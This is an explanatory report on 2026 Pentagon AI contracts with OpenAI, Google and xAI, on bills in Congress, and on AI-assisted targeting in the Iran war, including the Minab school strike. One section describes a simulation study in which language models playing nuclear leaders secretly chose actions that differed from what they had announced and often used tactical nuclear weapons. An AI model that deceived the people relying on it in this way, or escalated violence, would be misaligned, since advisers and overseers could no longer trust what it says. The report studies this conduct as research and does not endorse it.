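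OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change could not loosen its limits. The published text supports this only in part. A sentence about testing gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, but the limit on weapons refers to law and policy without a date. The surveillance clause cites laws such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 by year, but lawyers cite the act that way even though Congress has amended it many times.

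The question became practical in June, when the White House ordered a new version of the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). If OpenAI is right about its contract, weapons that use its models would still have to pass the 2023 tests even if the Pentagon relaxes them for other weapons. That would be a useful safeguard, but the Pentagon might well read the contract differently.

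### The March addition on surveillance

The original contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". Axios' *Scoop* pointed out that this left out the location, browsing and financial records that agencies can buy from data brokers, which were Amodei's main worry. After a public outcry, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Emil Michael to rework the text. The wording OpenAI published on 2 March bars intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired" personal information.

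As written, OpenAI's new wording is a big improvement and comes close to what Anthropic had wanted on surveillance. That makes it harder to explain why Hegseth signed Anthropic's designation the next day. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new wording proved the quarrel "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Perhaps the Pentagon objected less to the limit than to a supplier insisting on it, or perhaps it thought OpenAI's version conceded very little.

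The words "intentional" and "deliberate" could make the second explanation true. Analysts might buy location records for two million phones in a foreign border region, including 50,000 that belong to Americans. Asking the model to follow one American would break the contract. But if they asked it to find suspicious patterns in the whole collection and it flagged 200 Americans, they could say that they were looking for foreigners. Intelligence agencies call this "incidental collection" and have long considered it legal.

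In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, a former Pentagon official who worked on military AI called the word "intentionally" a "get out of jail free card". The published text does not define "surveillance", and Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would apply the word to compiling files on citizens from commercial databases. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but that does not weaken his objection.

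OpenAI also says the Pentagon has promised that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This could matter more than the wording about intentions, since those agencies do much of the Pentagon's surveillance. However, the promise does not appear in the clauses OpenAI published. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract would clear the matter up.

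Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, told a critic on X that she was not obliged to share the contract's text. She had also written that the Pentagon has no legal authority to analyse commercially available data at scale. But the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought Americans' location data without warrants, and the Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's lawyers had approved the purchases. If OpenAI's negotiators shared her mistake, they may not have known which gap the contract needed to close.

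### Whether a cloud model could choose targets

OpenAI runs its models for the Pentagon only in data centres, not on computers inside drones or missiles. It argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need a model on board.

This is partly right. A drone cannot use a distant model while the enemy is jamming its radio link, and delay is a problem even when the link works. At 160 kilometres an hour, a drone travels about 220 metres in five seconds, so a model that takes five seconds to answer cannot steer it into a moving truck. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that today's large language models are too big and slow to run on something like a drone.

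But choosing a target and steering towards it are separate jobs. A model in a data centre could analyse satellite images, pick out a rocket launcher and send its coordinates to a missile battery 200 kilometres away. The missile would guide itself and might take several minutes to arrive, so a five-second delay would hardly matter. If no person had selected the target, the model and the missile together would be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, which does not depend on where the software runs. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) makes the similar point that cloud networks can potentially run automated decisions, though they are easier to cut off if something goes wrong.

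Cloud-only deployment prevents a model from running on a drone, but the model can still help choose targets. OpenAI's limits on weapons do not prevent its models from ranking targets for an officer to approve, as the Maven Smart System already does.

OpenAI has also joined a team in a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms that respond to spoken orders. Its models are to turn the commander's words into digital instructions. The company considers this consistent with its policy, and it probably is, because a person gives the order. But an order such as "attack the tanks on that ridge" leaves many details for software to determine, so whether OpenAI's models stay within the policy's limit depends on which program in the chain determines them.

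### Who controls the safety software

OpenAI's most substantial promise is that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, including classifiers, which are programs that check requests and answers for forbidden uses. OpenAI can update them whenever it likes. Its engineers with security clearances also help military users, and the contract allows the company to post them to combatant commands. Anthropic had far less control, since it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov or block any use.

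A classifier processes what a user types, but that text often doesn't show how the answer will be used. A request to rank twelve vehicles by military value looks the same in a training exercise, in a plan that a colonel will review, and in an automatic system that fires at the top-ranked vehicle. A list of phone numbers may not show which owners are American. OpenAI's engineers could ask how answers will be used, but the Pentagon has nearly three million military and civilian staff, so the engineers would see only a small part of its work.

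If the software does work, OpenAI could block its model in the middle of an operation, because OpenAI runs the software and every request passes through it. The government wrongly said that Anthropic had this power.

In its June memorandum, the White House told agencies not to leave suppliers with that power or let them make material changes without the government's approval. Read strictly, the memorandum rules out OpenAI's arrangement. Officials could answer that they approved the safety software when they signed the contract, but if they must also approve each important update, OpenAI does not have full discretion.

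The law firm Crowell & Moring interprets the memorandum strictly in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), saying that it orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. OpenAI may therefore keep its control only as long as it does not block anything the Pentagon badly wants. Altman reportedly told employees in early March that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the technology.

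OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but it would first have to learn of the breach, which might occur in classified work that its engineers never saw. Since the D.C. Circuit's ruling in September, a software company that refuses to continue on the Pentagon's terms also risks receiving the same designation as Anthropic.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

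In September 2026, The Intercept published papers from its freedom-of-information lawsuit. One is version P00003 of OpenAI's agreement, which describes "OpenAI Mission Models" that are for national security work and "have minimal refusal rates". Another, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February, records that OpenAI accepted that version.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that OpenAI said it had never agreed to such language, and that the paper appeared to be a draft from before the Pentagon removed the phrase at the company's request. The Justice Department lawyer handling the lawsuit first confirmed that the paper was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and some days after that told the reporters that the paper was not the final version.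 The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft.

Both sides now agree that the Pentagon asked for the phrase, but it is less clear whether OpenAI ever accepted it. An official may have released the wrong file, or OpenAI may have signed the wording on 6 February and had it removed later that month. The Pentagon's statement that the phrase is not in any "active" contract fits either account, but OpenAI's denial fits only the first. The version of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. Releasing that passage would show whether the later version contains the phrase, and releasing the signed text from 6 February would show whether OpenAI had ever agreed to it.

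Fewer refusals are not scandalous in themselves. The consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, so an air force planner could not do much with it, and Anthropic also trained Claude Gov to refuse less. Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards", which goes further than the words do, because a model that seldom refuses can still run behind separate classifiers. But OpenAI had told the public in February that it would not remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work. A contract for models that almost never refuse would be hard to reconcile with that. (The Intercept has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024, though it was the Pentagon that released these papers.)

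The contract of 27 February also contains a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. Biddle notes that the papers released for Google and xAI have no such section. Its absence proves little, because the government had not yet handed over those companies' classified agreements.

### What Google and xAI accepted

Google has not published its contract. The best account comes from The Information, a technology news site that reported the terms in April. Other outlets have since repeated or partly confirmed them.

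| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful uses |
| Autonomous weapons | Barred where law or policy requires human control | "Should not" happen without appropriate human oversight and control | No limit made public |
| Surveillance of Americans | Intentional surveillance barred, including with bought data | "Should not" happen on a mass scale | No limit made public |
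| Safety software | OpenAI controls it | Google changes it at the government's request | No terms made public |
| Source of the terms | Extracts chosen by OpenAI | Press reports | Press reports |

Google's statement on weapons, unlike OpenAI's, mentions "target selection", according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, but it only states what the parties intend. The contract gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that if Google's safeguards stop the government from doing something lawful, Google has to remove them. Bullock also saw no guarantee on domestic surveillance in Google's contract like the one OpenAI seemed to have, though he warned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract could undermine that guarantee.

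Google defends its contract by saying that it is providing its ordinary commercial models on standard industry terms. A spokesperson told Axios that the company remains committed to the "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without proper human oversight (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Google may well mean this, but the contract it accepted does not let it act on that commitment.

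Google acted on its own judgment in a different way in February, when it dropped out of the drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm*. A company that does not build a product needs no contract clause to control how the customer uses it. Refusing particular uses this way is harder with a general-purpose model, and Google has now supplied one for every lawful use.

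Less is known about xAI. Bloomberg Government reported in February that its Grok models would run on the classified cloud and that xAI was competing in the drone-swarm contest, although Musk has long opposed developing "new tools for killing people". Musk's companies seem to have treated the Ukrainian and American armed forces very differently. Ukraine had to plead with SpaceX over the speed of its drones, while xAI has announced no limits on how the Pentagon may use Grok.

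These differences matter less than they might, because the Pentagon can choose among suppliers and so is only as restricted as the most permissive one. Suppose one company's software blocks 90% of a certain kind of request, another's blocks half and a third's blocks none. An officer who can switch freely between them will get an answer every time. The strictest contract still keeps the company that signed it out of work it objects to, and it may also protect the public while that company's model is much better than the others.

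### What employees asked for and what they got

OpenAI's deal caused dissent among its staff and a customer boycott of ChatGPT, and led at least one senior employee to resign. Altman told employees that the company should not have rushed the announcement and that it "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". The new surveillance wording came three days after the contract. It is the only change to a Pentagon contract in 2026 that clearly followed a protest, although customers and outside lawyers were also complaining, and employees may not have been the deciding influence. The weapons clause did not change.

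Close to 600 Google employees signed a letter against the classified deal when news of it leaked, and about 1,000 had signed by early May. That was about 0.5% of the roughly 190,000 employees at Google's parent company, compared with nearly 5% for the Maven letter in 2018. Some of the gap may be due to employees not knowing about the deal. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues had not heard of it, because Google never told its staff that it was negotiating or had signed one.

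Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote publicly that he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement and called its terms "shameful". Management replied in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the military and would continue to. The protest does not seem to have changed the contract. By May the anonymous researcher was hoping for little more than greater openness. In October, some DeepMind staff resigned over military sales.

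The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of Google's sales to armed forces. Unlike a petition, a union can protect members who speak up. But when the law compels a British employer to recognise a union, the employer only has to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. A strike purely over whom the company sells to, rather than the strikers' own working conditions, would also risk being unlawful. A union could therefore make it harder for Google to dismiss staff as it did in 2024, but probably could not force the company out of a contract.

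Other employees want to do this work. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it. They included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, its former head of research. Mulligan has said she would like to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place. These are senior people whose companies sell to the government or hope to, so their willingness is weak evidence of what ordinary engineers want. CSET's 2020 survey of AI professionals is better evidence, but it predates all of these contracts.

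### What the public thinks

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for limits on military AI, says a 2026 poll found "overwhelming concerns" among American voters about government surveillance with AI and about autonomous weapons without human oversight (*Senate NDAA draft strengthens human oversight of autonomous weapons*).

The result is believable because older polls found similar results. In an Ipsos survey at the end of 2020, 61% of respondents across 28 countries opposed using weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, though a group campaigning for a ban paid for the survey. But opinions shift depending on how the question is presented. In experiments published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to accept autonomous weapons when they read that the weapons would protect American troops or that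 other countries were developing them.

Asking people about weapons "without human oversight" also leaves out what the companies and the Pentagon are arguing about, since the Pentagon says it wants human oversight too. It would be more useful to ask people whether the president, the military or the supplier should set the limits when Congress has not. Someone who fears autonomous weapons might still not want Altman or Musk to set those limits.

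### What Congress has put into law

Congress has passed several laws about military AI, but they mostly require the Pentagon to report, plan and test. The defence policy act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The 2025 act added yearly reports on autonomous weapons until 2029. The 2026 act, passed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress in writing if it waives the directive's review, and to give the reasons and the waiver's expected duration.

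That act also requires the Pentagon to develop a common way of assessing the AI models it uses. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that this will be slow. The method is due in June 2027 and the first assessments in January 2028, almost two years after OpenAI's models were cleared for classified work. Assessment is compulsory only for systems with at least 500 users a year, so a powerful model used by a small targeting team could be exempt.

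None of these provisions bans mass surveillance using purchased data or requires a person to choose a weapon's targets. They also do not settle which terms a supplier may put in its contract.

Several senators introduced bills in 2026 that would go further. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, proposes to prohibit three military uses of AI, including launching nuclear weapons. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares this bill with the others. Slotkin's bill would require evidence that an AI system that uses force makes no more errors than trained people do, a comparison missing from Amodei's argument about reliability. Adam Schiff's would require tests with a realistic number of civilians present, and Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain results to a person for further review. But Just Security finds that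 no bill fully defines meaningful human control, or how much time and information a person needs to exercise it.

ARI has proposed a partial answer, a "five-second rule" that would guarantee the operator a few seconds to think before an AI weapon fires. This is a very low minimum, because an officer who spent five seconds on each target could approve 720 an hour with barely enough time to read each target's label.

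The most likely route into law is the defence policy act for 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would require systems to let an operator supervise them, stop them and take manual control, and would set up a record of failures and near misses. Its weaknesses, Liang notes, are that it is less specific about domestic surveillance than some of the separate bills and relies on a Pentagon testing office whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds. The House committee's looser version asks the Pentagon to write, within a year, a new policy that identifies which commanders are responsible for each use of force.

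The full House passed its 2027 National Defense Authorization bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk, while the Senate's was stalled. In mid-October Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. A week later, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was still urging lawmakers to include strong limits.

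OpenAI's limit on weapons applies wherever the law requires human control, so a new law requiring such control would strengthen the company's contract without any change to its text. The law would also bind the Pentagon when it used Google's and xAI's models, regardless of the terms those companies had signed.

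## Military AI in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. From the start, the Pentagon used AI to help choose targets. On the first morning, an American missile attack on a primary school in the southern city of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

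Supporters of military AI expect it to make attacks faster and more accurate with fewer staff. Critics fear it will lead armies to attack more often and with less thought. The war provides some evidence on both points, though governments control most of that evidence.

### What the software did

In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and that humans approved the strikes, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven, with Claude built in, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance.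 Outsiders can't tell how much of that work Claude did and how much Maven's other software did.

Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Central Command said it hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But that pace doesn't measure the software's speed, because planners choose many of the targets for an opening attack well in advance.

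None of these statements includes an error rate. To judge the software, an outsider would need to know how many of its proposed targets officers rejected, how many they attacked and how many of those attacks were mistakes. The outsider would also need the same figures for targets that people found without the software. Officials have an obvious reason to talk about speed instead, which benefits Palantir.

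### From sensor to strike

American forces handle a planned target in roughly the following steps. They can take a target that appears during the fighting, such as a moving missile launcher, through the same steps in minutes.

| Step | What people do | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Study images and intercepted signals | Mark likely objects in the images |
| Record | Enter the site's location and purpose in an intelligence database | Copy the entry into the targeting system |
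| Proposal | Decide which sites are worth attacking | Recommend and rank sites, summarise reports, answer questions |
| Checks | Confirm that the intelligence is current and estimate civilian harm | Flag old or inconsistent information |
| Legal review | Advise whether the attack would be lawful | Summarise the evidence |
| Approval | A commander decides | Nothing, formally |
| Strike | Choose the weapon and launch it | Suggest weapons and timing |

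Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of a Bloomberg report. People make the formal decision, but an officer who receives a ranked list of 500 sites will mostly think about those 500.

A language model is most useful at the proposal step, where a planner may have hundreds of pages to read about one site. But if its summary omits that the newest photograph is ten years old, the lawyer and the commander will both think the evidence is stronger than it is.

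### The school in Minab

In September a group of independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported on the attack. They interviewed 73 people for their report on Iran and studied satellite images, videos and weapon fragments, according to the activist news site YAC News in *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Two missiles hit the school, the second striking the upper floor, where children had moved after the first. The experts put the dead at 157, including 123 children, while Iranian state media have given figures as high as 182.

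The missiles hit the building they were aimed at, according to UN-backed experts who ruled out both a stray missile and accidental damage from an attack on the Revolutionary Guard compound next door (AP report in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The experts found that the United States had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and failed to check it properly (Reuters report in AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). They considered this reckless, which is more serious than negligence, and found "reasonable grounds" to believe the attack was a war crime, a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require. The White House rejected the experts' report. Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose. That could be true even if the experts are right, because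 the attackers may have aimed at the building without knowing it was a school.

American military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images showed that it no longer was one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that separate entrances had appeared by early 2016 and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The UN account cites a tip about a commander, while press accounts cite an outdated record. Both could be true if the old record made the tip easier to believe.

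Several people had a chance to catch the mistake. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note saying the site was a school. Three sources told CNN that staff had, for "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the targeting platform displayed such alerts (reported in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked their absence partly to staff cuts, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The laws of war require an attacker to take all feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows that the United States failed to take them.

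### Whether AI was to blame

Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review later told Bloomberg that Maven had included the school among its recommended sites for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much.

These accounts are mostly consistent. People wrote the record, failed to update it and approved the attack. The software passed the error on and may have made the target look better checked than it was. Similar mistakes also happen without AI. In 1999, American bombs killed three people at the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Planners had picked the wrong building, and databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

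No investigators have publicly found that AI caused the strike on the school, and none of these accounts says that a language model proposed it. But the sources describing the internal review are anonymous, and they may have reasons to blame the software, another agency or their superiors.

The Pentagon's inquiry could settle much of this. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, and the command then held on to it, according to Egypt Independent. An official told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that the delay arose because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the system. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not published them by 23 October, and Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to wait until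 after the midterm elections. Voters therefore could not take the findings into account, which weakens the argument that elected officials will answer for how the military uses AI.

Central Command and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World says the system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still cannot correct the military's main databases. The changes are sensible, and a program that compared every target with public maps might well have identified the school. But staff had ignored alerts before, so new ones will help only if an attack cannot go ahead until someone has dealt with them.

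### Experiments on trusting AI advice

Psychologists call the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion too readily "automation bias", and the habit of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine "algorithm aversion". Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers.

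People who knew least about AI were slightly more likely to distrust it, while those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much. The bias levelled off among those who knew most. Few of Maven's more than 100,000 users can be AI experts, and if soldiers behave the same way, a short training course could make a new user more dangerous by replacing distrust with overconfidence.

Soldiers may behave differently, however. A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with a similar sample of the public. The cadets were better at judging the AI's reliability and showed less automation bias. According to the study, reducing one of the two biases does not automatically reduce the other, and some of the risk comes from decisions by senior commanders rather than individual users. Minab seems to fit the second point, because better-trained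 operators would not have replaced the missing civilian-harm specialists.

Neither experiment reproduced wartime conditions, since no commander was pressing the participants for targets and their mistakes could not kill anyone. The cadets also had not spent months using a system that was usually right, after which people tend to stop checking.

Tests of the tools have given mixed results. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then. The figures also have little to do with Minab, where the system had the correct building but an incorrect description of it.

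Planning software has been improving quickly. In a US Air Force experiment in 2025, a program produced ten plans of attack in about eight seconds, while officers took 16 minutes to produce three. An official admitted that not all of the program's plans would have worked. In a later round, the Air Force said that 97% of the best program's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the officers'. The comparison favours the software because it sets the best program against ordinary teams, but selection alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

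### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A model that advises a government in a crisis would have to predict what the enemy will do next, which is harder to test than answering an officer's planning questions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

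On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

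No model gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to retaliation more often than to compliance. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but New Scientist reported that at least one side used a smaller, tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games.

Deadlines changed the results. Against rival models, Claude won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. These percentages are rough because each model played only 12 games against its rivals. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but would use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline brought defeat close, so a defence ministry that had tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it harmless.

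The simulation cannot show how likely a real government is to use nuclear weapons on a model's advice. The models were playing leaders in a game that had to have a winner, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. A human adviser would also know that real cities were at stake. Payne says such simulations need checking against how people reason. Max Lamparth and colleagues ran a similar check in 2024, giving language models and 214 national security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models tended to be more aggressive than the experts and were very sensitive to the scenario's wording.

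There is no public evidence that a language model advised Trump on whether to attack Iran. Payne's results are a good reason not to ask one for such advice, at least without first testing it under deadlines and other pressures.

### Does the technology make force more discriminating?

The case for precision weapons is strongest when the alternative is a less accurate weapon. A guided missile that destroys one building kills fewer bystanders than a dozen unguided bombs dropped around it. AI could reduce these deaths further by detecting a playground or a new wall that a tired analyst would miss.

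But a precise weapon hits whatever it is aimed at. At Minab, precision made things worse because two accurate missiles hit a full school. The UN experts also examined a strike the same day on Lamerd, where missiles scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes and killed 22 civilians, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Central Command denies attacking the city. If the experts are right, an accurate missile can still kill people over a wide area.

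Speed adds another problem. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of proposed targets are wrong, and that reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes when they have enough time but only 40% when they are rushed.

| | Proposed targets | Wrong proposals | Mistakes caught | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow planning | 100 | 2 | 80% | 0.4 |
| Fast planning, careful checks | 1,000 | 20 | 80% | 4 |
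| Fast planning, rushed checks | 1,000 | 20 | 40% | 12 |

With careful checks, each proposal is as safe as before, but ten times as many targets means ten times as many wrong strikes. To bring the number of wrong strikes back to 0.4, the software would have to cut the share of wrong proposals from 2% to 0.2%. Supporters can reply that the army might have attacked all 1,000 targets anyway over a longer war, in which case speed alone adds no mistakes, though the rushed checks still triple the number of mistakes.

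Checking targets carefully requires staff. If comparing old and new photographs takes two hours per target, checking 1,000 targets takes 2,000 hours, or 250 eight-hour shifts. An army that uses AI to cut its planning staff could spend part of the saving on more reviewers. The Pentagon seems to have cut the number of reviewers before Minab.

The war therefore does not support the claim that AI has already made American force more discriminating. It does not refute the claim either, because nobody has published the number of mistaken strikes with and without the software, and one terrible error is not enough for a comparison.

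### Does it make force easier to use?

Critics also worry that military AI could make governments more willing to go to war. In the earlier example of deterrence, the attacker's net result from attacking strong forces was −20. If better targeting cut the attacker's expected losses from 50 to 25, the result would be +5 and the attack would go ahead. Software that helps a democracy deter an invasion can also make the losses from starting a war look small.

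In survey experiments published in 2015, James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found Americans somewhat more willing to support an attack by drones than one that put soldiers at risk. It is much harder to show that AI was decisive in the choice to attack Iran. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 with far larger targeting staffs and no such software, and air power had already made it possible to bomb a distant country at little risk to American troops. Trump also began the Iran war without a vote of Congress, which probably did more than Maven to make it easier to start.

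AI more plausibly affected how much the United States attacked once the war had begun. Commanders who can prepare hundreds of extra targets in time for the first day will be tempted to attack them, particularly if their superiors measure success by the number of strikes.

Speed matters more to a country under attack than to one that chooses when to attack. A country under missile attack may have minutes to find the launchers, and slow planning would get its own people killed. The United States chose the date of its attack on Iran, and the school was a building that could not move. Unless the report of a commander at the site really left no time, planners could have spent another day looking at photographs of the school.
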